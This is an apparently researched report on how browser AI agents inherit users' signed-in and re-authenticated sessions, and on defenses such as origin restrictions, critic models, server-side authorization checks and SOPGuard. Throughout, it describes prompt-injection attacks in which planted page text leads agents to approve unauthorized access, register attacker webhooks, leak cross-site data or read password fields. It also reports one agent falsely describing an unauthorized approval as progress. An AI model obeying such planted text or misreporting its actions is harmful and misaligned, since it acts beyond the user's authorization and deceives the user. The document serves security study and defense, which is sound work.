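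Restarting the window matters much less when sensitive actions are rare and scattered. If they come at random, one every six hours on average, a restarting two-hour window is open 28% of the time, because the probability that at least one action fell within the last two hours is 1 − *e*^(−2/6). A fixed window would be open 25% of the time. Restarting adds more open time during bursts of activity, such as setting up a new project, which is also the sort of work people might hand to an agent.

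The agent's own actions presumably restart the timer too. If the developer leaves for lunch at 11:30 and the agent creates a webhook at 11:55 as part of its task, the window would last until 13:55, even though no person has done anything on GitHub since before lunch. Claude in Chrome can run scheduled tasks, but the shortest interval Anthropic lists is daily, so one such task would not keep a two-hour window open between runs.

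### What Chrome's origin sets and critic narrow

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two restrictions on what an agent in the user's own browser can do with the sites where the user is signed in.

One restriction limits the agent to certain *origins*. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers use to keep sites apart, so https://github.com is one origin and a bank's website is another. During a task, the planning model proposes origins to use, and a separate gating function, which never receives the content of web pages, decides which are relevant. The full design sorts them into two sets. The agent may read pages from *read-only* origins, and may also click and type on *read-writable* ones. Chrome leaves frames from origins outside these sets out of the model's input. It also checks attempts to move to a new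 origin, whether they come from the model or the page.

Confining the agent to one site removes much of the elevated access it would otherwise inherit. If the developer is signed in to four services, each with an elevation window that is open 25% of the time independently of the others, an unrestricted agent has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of finding at least one window open. If Chrome confines the agent to GitHub, the chance falls to 25%. The agent then couldn't use an open window at the developer's email provider, even if a page had misled it.

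On GitHub, the issue list and the SSH key settings page share an origin, and the browser sends the same session cookie to both. GitHub attaches elevation to the session, so an origin-based rule that lets an agent reach the issues also lets it reach the elevated settings. OpenAI's extension has the same limitation because it asks for the user's approval by website host.

The read-only set could help with the 10:20 request. If Chrome classed GitHub as read-only for a summary, the agent could not fill in the form that adds a key. However, Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. Even a strict read-only rule would not cover everything in the table, because anyone who can view recovery codes can misuse them.

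Chrome's other restriction, the User Alignment Critic, can tell one action from another within a site. It is a second model, and it checks each action after the planning model has proposed it:

1. The critic receives information about the proposed action, but none of the unfiltered web content that might have misled the planning model.
2. It compares the action with the user's stated goal and approves or rejects it.
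3. After a rejection, the planning model gets feedback and tries another plan. After repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

At 10:20 the critic is the more useful protection. Adding an SSH key isn't part of summarizing issues, so the critic should reject it regardless of what text in an issue prompted the agent to try.

A vaguer task is harder for the critic to check against. If the developer had asked the agent to "get deployment working again", adding a key would fit the goal, and the critic might be unable to determine whether the key was the developer's or a stranger's. Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the planning model, a consequence of keeping web content away from it. Of the four tests, the critic addresses the task test and leaves the action test open, and its verdict comes from a model, not a person. It also has no evident way to account for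 elevation, because the service keeps the timer in its own records. An action that would have triggered a password prompt at 9:50 would look the same to Chrome as one that goes through without a prompt at 10:20.

Chrome scans pages for prompt injection and asks the user to confirm some actions, but Google's help page warns that its safeguards don't guarantee protection and that monitoring is the user's most important defense.

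### The case for sharing

Sharing the user's session has considerable benefits. The agent doesn't have to sign in, a step that often fails according to Google's guide for developers. Company dashboards are commonly behind a single sign-on system or a private network that an agent's separate browser can't get through, but a user who has already passed those checks can put the agent to work at once. Users who see fewer password prompts are also less tempted to work around them.

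Sharing the browser also keeps the user's credentials local. According to EFF, a Comet user's password stays on their device, where only the browser handles it. The user doesn't have to type it into a browser on another company's machine or leave a signed-in session there. Other private information can still leave the device, because the Assistant sends screenshots of the pages it works on to Perplexity's servers, and those pages may show an address, an invoice or a recovery code.

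Finally, the user can watch the agent work. Claude's actions appear in a visible Chrome window as they happen. Auto browse marks its tab with a glow, lists its steps in a side panel and has a button for taking over. A user who is watching may well catch the agent on the wrong website or halfway through the wrong form. But both products keep working while the user is in another tab, and adding a key takes a few clicks, so the key may already be in place by the time the step appears in the list.

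These advantages all come from sharing the login. If the project was private, the agent had to be signed in at 10:20, but it would have written the same summary without elevation. Closing the elevation window when the agent took over would therefore not have affected that task. To do that, GitHub would have to know that an agent had taken over, which it can't tell from the cookie because the cookie hasn't changed.

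## What agents do in a signed-in session when a page misleads them

The developer's agent could have added a key or registered a webhook at 10:20, though it most likely did neither. How much the developer can rely on that depends on how agents treat the text they read. Researchers test this mainly by planting instructions in web pages and counting how often agents follow them.

### Approvals the user never asked for

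Hossen's June 2026 experiment is the closest to the developer's situation. Hossen ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in Browser Use and gave them two tasks on a web server built for the experiment.

In the *consent task*, the user asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. The page contains a planted two-sentence note, worded like ordinary workflow advice, that presents an access review as the cause of the delay and links to it. The link opens a consent page for giving an outside application access to the user's account, with a single button to approve. The user asked only for a summary, so any approval is unauthorized.

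In the *webhook task*, the user asks the agent to complete whatever setup tasks a guide lists as pending. The planted note gives an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Registering a webhook is a normal part of the setup work the user delegated, but the user never chose the address, so the request doesn't cover sending billing events there.

Without a defense, the agents completed the unauthorized action in all 73 runs, 53 on the consent task and 20 on the webhook task. On the consent task, they did so even though the page always displayed a permission with "privileged" in its name and, in 10 of the 53 runs, also asked the reader to review the request before approving. In one run, GPT-5.5's final summary reported the approval as progress on the export.

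Attack runs alone can't show that the note caused the approvals, or whether a defense blocks anything besides attacks. Hossen therefore added three control conditions:

- **Harmless page.** The user gives the same task, but the note on the page is innocuous.
- **Authorized task.** The user names the application and account to approve, or the webhook address to register.
- **Near miss.** The user authorizes access to one account, but the consent page requests access to another.

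The table gives the number of runs in which the action went through. Together, its cells cover all 370 runs of the main evaluation.

| Condition | No defense | Written policy | Check at the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 73 of 73 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 70 |
| Harmless page | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 73 |
| Authorized task | 19 of 19 | 9 of 10 | 73 of 73 |
| Near miss | not run | not run | 0 of 13 |

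When the page was harmless, no agent sent a request, so the agents were not approving things at random. In the consent task, the harmless page also lacked the link to the consent page, so this control changed two things at once. The harmless webhook guide kept its link to the settings page, and no agent registered anything in 20 runs.

### A written policy and a check at the service

Hossen tried two defenses based on the rule that only the user's task can authorize an approval. In one, Hossen added a paragraph to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt with instructions to treat page text as untrusted and refuse to grant any access the task didn't require. The model still approved the access in 7 of 10 attacks. It also failed to complete one of the ten approvals the user had asked for.

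The other defense was a check in the server, which worked as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the server receives a list of what the task authorizes. For an approval, the list names the application and the account. For a webhook, it gives the exact address. A request for a summary produces an empty list.
2. The agent works as before, with nothing added to its prompt.
3. When a request to approve or register something arrives, the server compares it with the list and completes it only if it matches.

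The check stopped every attack, but it did not keep the agents from being misled. They sent the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs, often more than once, and the server rejected all 103 requests. All 73 authorized runs went through.

In near-miss runs where the user had named an archive account but the page requested access to the main one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the main account in 5 of 5 runs. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all 8 of its runs and submitted nothing. The list has to be exact, because one that named only the application would have allowed Haiku's approvals.

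The server's check blocked 53 consent attacks, but it didn't cover what the agent told the user afterwards. In 49 of them, the agent's final answer recommended approving the access review as a next step. In two more, the agent falsely reported that the access had been approved. A user who follows such a recommendation personally approves an action the attacker chose. The service then has real evidence that a person approved the action, but no sign that the person was acting on a planted note.

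### Small samples and fixed pages

Each combination of model, task and defense had only 5 to 10 runs. If an action succeeds in *n* out of *n* runs, Hossen's 95% confidence interval for the true rate has a lower bound of 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 69% for ten runs and 48% for five. Pooling the 73 runs would give a much narrower interval, but it would be misleading because every run of a task used the same planted note. Repeated runs measure how much a model's behavior varies on one set of pages and give little information about other pages.

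Some smaller tests indicate how much the results depend on the pages. On an earlier version of the consent pages, the older model GPT-5.4 approved the access in 4 of 10 attacks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 approved it in all 10. When Hossen worded the note less directly and moved it into small print, Haiku approved the access in 4 of 10 attacks and GPT-5.4 in none. A 100% success rate therefore applies to a direct note in a prominent place.

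The written policy also did much better on those earlier pages, where 1 of 10 attacks succeeded, compared with 7 of 10 on the later pages. The earlier pages' addresses and markup labeled the parties by role, and their text used the same standard consent-screen vocabulary as the policy. If the pages made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The model was most likely responding to the labels. Real attackers don't label their pages, so testing on labeled pages can overstate how well a defense works.

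Because the server compared fixed values, the result for the check depends less on sample size than on whether the list is right. Hossen's program for producing the list recognized two exact forms of wording and treated every other task as authorizing nothing. A program that had to interpret ordinary requests would make mistakes, either blocking something the user wanted or allowing something they didn't. The rule also means that someone who asks an agent to "complete any pending setup" gets a rejection even when the webhook address in the guide is genuine, and has to repeat the request with the address in it. To use the check, a service would also need a way to tell that an agent is controlling the session and a way to receive the list that web pages can't alter.

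Hossen's test server had no login and never asked for re-authentication, so the experiment shows agents misusing a session but doesn't measure elevation windows. It is indirectly relevant to them because the server always behaved like a service with an open window. An agent that followed such a note on GitHub during an open window would presumably have succeeded too. If the window had been closed, GitHub would have asked for a password first, and Hossen didn't test how agents respond to such a request.

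### Reaching from one site into another

Hossen's agents read a note on one origin and acted on a different origin. Browsers normally enforce a *same-origin policy*, which stops a script on one origin from reading or changing a page from another, so a malicious site in one tab can't read the bank account in the next. An agent can carry information and actions across that boundary because it isn't a script in a page.

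Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether agents in seven browsers could read a frame from a different origin than the page containing it. They built pages on two domains, each naming different animals that a fictional Alice likes, and embedded one page in a frame inside another. An agent that named an animal mentioned only in the frame must have read the frame. ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet all did so. Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas outside Agent Mode didn't. The researchers repeated each failed attempt at least three times, because an agent may refuse once and comply later.

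The researchers used this access to steal data through Atlas in Agent Mode. An outer page got the agent to summarize a frame from another origin and enter the summary into a form, which then submitted itself to the attacker. An embedded frame could also steal from the page around it, as a malicious advertisement might. Claude, Gemini and Comet had the access needed for such an attack, but their models refused to follow the planted instructions. The researchers also demonstrated Claude changing a page on another origin, but the change went ahead only after a user answered "Yes" in the chat.

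The planted text in these tests was crude, and one of the prompts explicitly asked the agent to do what the page specified. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it contained no complete injection attack. That description of the evidence is fair, but the researchers were examining what happens after an injection succeeds, and other work had already shown that injections can succeed. They conclude that the separation between sites in these browsers has become only as strong as the model's resistance to planted text. Their one complete attack is on Atlas, which people can no longer use.

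They also found that Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude could read the text in a password field even when it appeared on screen as dots. In a shared session, the agent may therefore be able to read a password that the user has typed but not submitted.

The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution on their website, last updated in April 2026, and warn particularly about Claude for Chrome because its extension can run its own code inside web pages.

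### Cookies that follow the agent

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which describes attacks that use the session more directly. In one, a user asks an agent to summarize an attacker's document, and the text directs the agent to another service where the user is signed in. The browser attaches the user's cookie, and the agent reads the user's personal page. The agent then leaks a detail from that page by opening a web address that contains it.

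Trail of Bits compares this to the forged requests that websites learned to block years ago. With a conventional forged request, the attacker can cause an action but usually can't read the reply, because the same-origin policy prevents it. An agent does read the reply, which also puts protected pages such as GitHub's recovery codes at risk. Hossen recounts a similar problem that Brave had disclosed in 2025, in which a comment on a public page led Comet's agent to fetch a one-time code from the user's mailbox.

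In another of the attacks, a page gets the agent to open a login link for the attacker's account. This starts a valid session, but it signs the user in to that account instead of their own. The user may then enter private information there without knowing whose account it is.

Trail of Bits sorts such attacks by how data moves: planted text enters the agent's conversation, private data from signed-in sites enters it, and the agent sends data out. Planted text alone can only mislead the user. If the agent can also send data out, the attack can leak the conversation, and if the agent has access to signed-in sites as well, it can leak data from the user's accounts. Blocking any one of these three flows prevents the theft of account data, and the company's simplest suggestion is to keep the agent from browsing with the user's cookies.

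The company didn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure, and it gave no success rates. The attacks show that these things were possible in several browsers at the time of testing, but not how likely such an attack is to work on a given product or whether the vendor has since fixed the problem.

### Restoring the boundary in software

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents leak private information from one site to another. (This team is not the one that recorded agents' typing and mouse movements.) In each run, the user first has the agent handle private information on one site, such as a bank or an airline, and then gives it an ordinary task on another, such as replying to a Reddit post. The second page contains text planted to make the agent reveal the private information. The agent still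 has that information in its history, so it doesn't need to return to the first site. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

They combined ten kinds of private site with five kinds of public site and tested five agents. Leak rates varied widely by destination. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, running GPT-5.4, leaked in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private data when the destination was a Google Form. On Reddit pages, it leaked in 3% to 42% of runs. That range rose to between 31% and 73% when the researchers had another model refine the planted text over many attempts.

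The commercial browsers had to be tested by hand, with three runs for each of the 50 combinations. Atlas leaked in 99 of its 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92. Most of the pages were GPT-5.4's imitations of real sites, but a smaller test of BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages gave similar results.

Some leaks happened without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked the agent to summarize the whole page in a text box, BrowserOS copied the frame's private data into the box every time. The agent was arguably doing what the user had asked. The researchers observed no leaks when the two sites were on separate pages and neither contained planted text.

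Their remedy, SOPGuard, rebuilds the same-origin policy around the agent:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from that data, such as a summary or an average, the new text inherits the labels of whatever went into it.
3. When the agent is about to enter text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
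4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the entry.

The difficulty is deciding which origin labels new text should inherit. Labeling every new text with every origin the agent has visited would be safe but would cause constant false alarms. SOPGuard instead prompts the model to identify the earlier data it used. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct set of origins stayed at 0.955 or higher, where 1 is perfect, even with ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini scored lower, so the method may work poorly with weaker models.

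In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero and added 2% to 6% to running time, while the agent did its tasks about as well as before. The rate is zero partly because Wang and colleagues don't count transfers the user has approved as leaks, so a person who clicks "Approve" without thinking would not add to it. Attackers who know about SOPGuard can also try to mislead the model about where its data came from, but the leak rate rose only slightly when the researchers tried this.

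Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that doesn't rely on the model's self-reports. The browser would keep a list of every origin that has contributed to the conversation. If the list had one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin. If it had two or more, the agent could send no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced it. This rule would have stopped both of Hossen's attacks, because each required the agent to move from the page with the note to another origin. It would also block many ordinary tasks, such as comparing two shops.

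SOPGuard would probably have caught the webhook attack, where the agent typed an address from one origin into a form on another. It would apparently have missed the consent attack, because it checks text the agent enters, and in that attack the agent only pressed an approval button.

Neither rule helps with the developer's request at 10:20, because the issues and the SSH key settings share an origin. If a stranger posts a key in an issue and the agent copies it into the settings page, every label matches.

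Detecting the planted text in advance would address this case, but none of the five detectors Wang and colleagues tested was reliable. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of contaminated pages but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of contaminated pages.

### Vendors' own attack rates

Some recent results from AI companies' own tests look far better. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other area in its agent safety tests, with gains in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder, attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. The rates for two other Anthropic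 models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were 2.6% and 2.8%.

These rates don't contradict Hossen's. Anthropic tests each model both alone and behind its browser extension's safeguards, while Hossen ran models without such safeguards in an open-source framework. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also older and smaller than Opus 5. A user of a current commercial agent is probably much safer than the 73 out of 73 suggests. But each rate applies only to one model in one product. Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.2, by November 2026 (reviewed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), and developers can put any model into an agent with few safeguards.

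Attack success also depends on the interface and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

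If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have passed a 78.6% success rate by the eighth attempt and been almost certain to succeed long before the 200th. Their actual progress was much slower, which suggests that some attack scenarios worked quickly and others hardly ever did. An average rate hides this difference, and an attacker will look for the scenarios that work.

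The wording of planted text seems to affect whether it misleads an agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner put an openly labeled instruction for agents on their page, and Claude, Gemini and Comet refused it. Wang and colleagues wrote text that fit the page, such as a note on how to handle an issue, and Comet leaked information in more than half of its runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hossen's note likewise read as part of the job and never told the agent to disregard its task. The studies used different tasks and product versions, so wording probably doesn't explain all of the difference, but their results consistently suggest that it matters. They also show that once an agent has been misled, nothing in the signed-in session stops it.

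### A low attack rate in an elevated session

Attackers can use an agent's elevated access through planted text only if the text misleads the agent, so halving the attack rate should roughly halve the number of accounts they reach this way. Attackers have also long tricked people into approving requests on genuine consent pages, and a careful agent might well refuse a request that a hurried person would approve.

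Zero successes in 129 scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true success rate were 2.3% and the scenarios were independent trials, a test of that size would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, since (1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05. The scenarios also aren't a random sample of future attacks, because they use attacks that testers already know about, and vendors train and adjust their agents against known attacks.

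Even if only a small share of agents follow planted text, the successes add up, because leaving the text in place takes almost no effort. Suppose an attacker posts an issue on a popular project, 1,000 developers' agents read it, and 2% of them follow it. If each developer has an elevation window open 25% of the time, the attacker can expect to complete a protected action on about 5 accounts (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25). If all the windows were closed, the same 20 agents would still be misled, but each would face a password prompt. The attacker also doesn't need to know whose window is open, because the text stays on the page for agents to read later.

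A single mistake can do more damage in an elevated session, though the agent is no easier to mislead there. The user can delete a foolish comment the agent posts, but an SSH key it adds for an attacker keeps working even after the vendor fixes whatever let the attack through. A 2% attack success rate may be acceptable for comments and far too high for keys, yet a vendor's single figure for browser use covers both.

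Attack rates also leave out errors that agents make without an attacker. In Hossen's near-miss runs, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted approvals for the wrong account. A model could resist every known injection and still make that mistake, and in an elevated session the service would carry out the approval without a further check.

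## Agents with a browser session of their own

Planted text can mislead an agent in a separate browser just as easily as in a shared one. But the separate browser lacks the user's cookies, so a misled agent has no account to act in until someone logs in. The user normally logs in during a handback, and how much the agent can do afterwards depends on what happens to that login session.

### Logging in to ChatGPT's cloud browser

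ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's mode for longer tasks, has a cloud browser that runs on a separate computer and can keep working after the user shuts their own. It doesn't use the tabs, cookies, saved passwords or extensions on the user's device. When a task needs an account, the login goes as follows, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*:

1. ChatGPT reaches a sign-in page and pauses.
2. A separate model reviews the sign-in request, and the place where the user's details would go, for signs of phishing.
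3. The user gets a sign-in form with the website's address and a preview of the page, and can inspect the live website before typing anything.
4. The user enters a username and password. The form passes them straight to the remote browser. The model doing the task never receives them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.
5. If the website also wants a two-factor code, such as one from a text message, the user enters that too.
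6. ChatGPT resumes the task in the signed-in session.
7. The session's cookies stay in the cloud browser, where later tasks can use them until the login expires or the user clears them.

The phishing review exists because in a handback the agent has chosen the page, perhaps by following a planted link, and the user first sees it when asked for a password. People who log in for themselves have usually opened the website on purpose. The review lowers the risk, but it is one model checking another's choice, so the user still has to look at the address.

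Logging in this way was awkward at first. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a trial the day after OpenAI announced the feature. Logging in didn't work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login, and at other times ChatGPT asked the reviewer to take over a browser whose controls had frozen. On an iPhone, a site with a simple password login worked, and another worked after the reviewer took over and solved several CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. Both logins were then also available from the Mac, because they belonged to the cloud browser rather than the phone.

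### From takeover to a sign-in form

OpenAI's earlier product, the ChatGPT agent of 2025, paused at logins and prompted the user to take control of the whole browser. It captured no screenshots until the user gave control back, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Cookies persisted between sessions. OpenAI advised users to avoid sensitive logins or log out when done, and to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. It has since withdrawn the product.

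The cloud browser that followed in July 2026 worked only on public pages, according to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It did not accept credentials, work with password managers or make payments, and tasks that needed any of these stopped. OpenAI added sign-in on August 25, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

For those few weeks, the cloud browser couldn't have an elevated session because it had no signed-in session to elevate. A misled agent could still submit a public form or disclose information it had, possibly including details from an email account the user had separately connected to ChatGPT. But it couldn't add a key to an account, compare plans in the user's utility account, or update records in accounting software. OpenAI now gives the last two as example uses of the browser.

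A user who takes over the browser can perform a sensitive action personally, while a user who fills in the sign-in form supplies only the credentials and leaves the rest to the agent. In a takeover, the user could enter the password, add the access key, and then return control. For this task, a person would have chosen and added the exact key, although the elevation window would still be open when the agent resumed. The cloud browser still allows takeover when ChatGPT gets stuck or when the user asks for it.

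### A hidden password and an open session

The sign-in form keeps the password from the model but does not limit what the agent can do in the session.

Hiding the password from the agent is worthwhile because planted text can't get a model to reveal a password it never received. It also makes any other accounts with the same password safer. It limits elevation somewhat too, because the agent can't re-enter the password by itself when a service requires it again, unless the user has given it a tool that fills in credentials.

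But the cookie left in the cloud browser is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, as Notebookcheck points out. If a service follows the two-week session lifetime that Bingler and colleagues consider reasonable, a login made for a 20-minute task remains usable for about a thousand times as long as the task took.

The login may even elevate the session. It doesn't at GLPI, but it can at a service that relies on OpenID Connect's *max_age*, which counts a login like any other proof of identity. If the service accepts any proof less than 15 minutes old, a user who logs in to the agent's browser at 10:21 also clears the agent to make sensitive changes until 10:36. The same change would bring up a prompt in the user's everyday browser if the last login there was days ago. The agent can therefore start a task with more power just after a handback than it would have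 had in the shared session.

Clearing the cookies after every task makes this worse in one respect, because each task then begins with a new login and so, on such a service, with elevated access. If the user instead kept one login for two weeks and gave the agent one task a day, only the first of the fourteen tasks would start with elevated access, but the agent would have ordinary access to the account throughout. A service that treats login and re-authentication as separate events, as GLPI does, avoids this trade-off.

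### The argument for handback

Supporters of separate sessions can argue that handback puts a person behind every elevation the agent ever has:

1. The agent's browser starts signed out.
2. Only the user can log in there.
3. The user logs in for the task at hand.
4. The permission ends with the task.
5. Therefore any elevation in that browser comes from something a person did for this task.

Even if all of these conditions hold, the login is not yet fully a human act, because it doesn't approve an exact action and permission for a whole task lasts too long. It would still be clearly better than an elevation window that the user opened for something else. But products built around handback tend to break these conditions, usually to save the user from logging in again.

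An agent's own browser starts signed out when it is new, but it often keeps the user's logins for later sessions. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of the security of browser agents, uses the term *semi-stateful remote agent* for one that lets the user enter credentials and preserves them across sessions. ChatGPT's cloud browser now fits that description.

Manus, a general-purpose agent that also works in a cloud browser, goes further. After the user logs in by hand and agrees to save the login, Manus encrypts the website's cookies and local storage (data the website keeps in the browser) and uploads them to its servers. When the user starts another task, Manus loads them into a new *sandbox*, a sealed-off remote computer, and the website treats the new browser as signed in. Manus' *Introducing Cloud Browser* presents avoiding interruptions as the purpose of the feature. The saved login also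 works across devices, so a task started from a laptop at home can use a session opened from a work computer.

Amazon offers developers a similar function in AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser they can rent for their agents. AWS's *Using browser profiles* describes how to log in to a website once, save the browser's cookies and local storage as a profile, and start later sessions from that profile already signed in. The feature is meant for customers who run hundreds or thousands of automated sessions a day, and it cuts the setup time for each from minutes to tens of seconds, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026). Several browsers can use one profile at the same time.

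Saved cookies can carry elevation into new browsers if the service keeps the expiry time in its own session record, as GLPI does. If a developer re-authenticates at 10:00, saves the profile at 10:05 and starts five browsers from it at 10:10, all five present the same cookie. A service of this type has one record for all five, so it treats them all as elevated. AWS's note that changes in one session aren't visible in other sessions running at the same time refers to the data in each browser, not to the service's record.

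If each protected action restarts the timer, agents that share a login also keep the window open for one another. A window with a two-hour limit was open 28% of the time when protected actions came at random times, averaging one every six hours. If five agents each act that often, and a person re-authenticates whenever the window lapses, it is open 81% of the time, since 1 − *e*^(−5 × 2/6) ≈ 0.81.

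Some products keep each agent's logins separate, and users complain about it. In *Grok Bot*, an August 2026 post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that each agent has its own browser and needs its own login and two-factor step, even when another agent is already signed in to the same account. The user filed this as a bug because the launch notes had promised one login for all agents. Someone running ten agents would have to take over ten times to log in, which helps explain why developers build ways to avoid this.

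Only the user can log in, but a program can skip the login by copying the user's cookies. *agentcookie* (2026) is open-source software for people whose agent runs on a second Mac. It monitors Chrome's cookie file on the user's main computer and sends every change, encrypted, to the second machine, so the agent is signed in to the same websites as the user. The software is designed to run with nobody present. By default it copies all cookies, but the user can restrict it to a list of websites.

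Copied cookies put the agent back in the user's own session, including its elevation. If the user types a password in Chrome at 10:00 and the service marks the session as elevated in its own records, the copy already on the second Mac becomes elevated at the same moment, so the program may not need to send anything.

Copying can be narrower. *SPIRITT Agent*, a Chrome extension, shares one website's cookies at a time, after the user selects the site and clicks a button, and the user can revoke each share. Eigent, whose software imports cookies for its agents, recommends test accounts or accounts set up for automation, and warns against importing sessions with broad administrative access. Clicking to share a site's cookies is at least a person's decision about that site, but it doesn't prove who the person is, and the service isn't involved.

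**Logging in for the task at hand.** When ChatGPT pauses for a login in the middle of a task, the user knows what the login is for. Manus' *Cloud Browser* instead advises users to log in to accounts they use often, such as Gmail, GitHub and the payment service Stripe, before assigning any task, so that nothing interrupts the work later. A login made on Monday in case it is useful was not made for Thursday's task, so it fails the task test, just as a password typed for an unrelated key does.

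A login also gives the agent much more access than the task needs. Someone who signs in so that the agent can read a few GitHub issues gives it the use of their account, because an ordinary GitHub login isn't limited to reading. Unlike with a shared session, the user chose to let the agent into GitHub, but they had no way to limit what it could do there.

By default, an agent's signed-in access continues after the task ends in ChatGPT's cloud browser, and in Manus and AgentCore once someone has saved a login. The user has to end it by hand. In ChatGPT, clearing a website's data in the settings signs the cloud browser out of that site. Manus has a button to delete all stored logins, but cautions that sessions already running may keep theirs. It also warns that a shared link to a sandbox may include an active login, so the next person to operate the session might not be the user.

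Developers can give an agent a browser session of its own. The Playwright automation framework has an isolated mode in which each session starts with no saved state, according to Playwright's *User profile*. It can also keep a profile on disk, which preserves logins between tasks. Closing an isolated browser ends the agent's access because its cookies are deleted. In a browser that stays signed in, an elevation window can stay open after the task ends. If the agent finishes at 10:25 and the window runs until noon, a second task at 11:00 also has elevated access.

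The argument therefore holds only if each task gets a new browser, only the user can enter credentials, and the service doesn't treat a login as re-authentication. Under those conditions, the agent gets no elevated access unless the user passes a re-authentication prompt during the task. After that, the service's timer and the agent's own good behavior limit what it does with that access, as they would in a shared session.

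### The 10:00 example in a remote browser

Suppose the developer again replaces a GitHub deploy key at 10:00 and wants a summary of a project's open issues at 10:20, but this time asks an agent in a cloud browser. If the project is public, the agent can read the issues without an account. An instruction planted in an issue may still mislead the agent, but it isn't signed in, so it can't open the developer's SSH key settings.

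If the project is private, the agent pauses for a handback and the developer logs in at 10:21. GitHub now has two sessions for the same person. The one in the developer's Chrome is elevated until 12:00. The new one in the cloud browser isn't elevated if GitHub, like GLPI, doesn't count an ordinary login as re-authentication. In that case, when the agent follows the planted text and tries to add a key, GitHub asks for a password, which the agent has to get from the developer. A password request in the middle of a summary is odd enough that the developer might well ask why, and the shared session never gave them that chance.

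The result changes if the developer has used the cloud browser before. The table is based on a private project and GitHub's two-hour limit. In every row except the third, the developer replaced the key in Chrome.

| What happened before 10:20 | Is the agent's browser signed in? | Is it elevated at 10:20? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer had never used GitHub in the cloud browser | No | No |
| The developer logged in there yesterday, and the cookies stayed | Yes | No |
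| The developer re-authenticated there at 10:00 so that the agent could replace the key | Yes | Yes |
| A program copied the cookies from the developer's Chrome | Yes | Yes |

The third row is the least obvious. The developer followed the handback procedure fully. The agent paused, a person typed the password, and replacing the key was the assigned task. Twenty minutes later, the agent starts a different task in the same browser while the re-authentication window is still open. A separate session keeps the developer's own elevation from reaching the agent's tasks, but elevation granted for one of those tasks can carry over to the next.

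A separate session makes an agent less likely to find the re-authentication window open. If the cloud browser needs re-authentication only once in a 40-hour week, and the developer doesn't extend the two-hour window, the chance falls from 25% with a shared profile to 5%. In practice it would probably be higher than 5%, because people tend to give an agent several related tasks in a row.

### Passkeys, streamed passwords and device-bound cookies

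Handback works with passwords and one-time codes because a person can type them in one place while a browser elsewhere submits them. Phishing sites exploit the same property. Passkeys lack it by design, since each works only on its own website and the user normally unlocks it on a device within reach. A cloud browser runs on hardware in a data center, out of the user's reach.

Delitz (2025), writing for the passkey company Corbado, concludes that agents on a server cannot trigger the fingerprint or PIN step, and recommends that users log in with the passkey themselves and grant the agent a limited, temporary access token. *What are passkeys for AI agents*, by Notte, a company that runs cloud browsers for agents, describes two options for when the website offers no such token. Many websites still accept a password and a second factor, so the user can keep that login method available for the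 agent. Otherwise, a person can enroll a passkey once through Notte's view of the remote browser, after which the agent reuses the cookies. A person has to return whenever the website asks for the passkey again.

If the user keeps password sign-in enabled for the agent, an attacker can use it too. The user then still has a password that others could steal, which is what they adopted the passkey to get rid of.

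The barrier isn't absolute. An AI-generated answer posted by khowe085 in *Passkey Beta issues* says that Windows remote desktop can pass a passkey request back to the user's own computer, where the usual PIN or fingerprint dialog appears. This is weak evidence about any particular product, but the idea is sound, and a cloud browser could in principle do the same. Copying the passkey to the remote machine would be worse, because the user would have to make the agent provider's computer a trusted device. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Chrome must register a device as trusted, with keys held in the device's security chip, before the user's synced passkeys work there.

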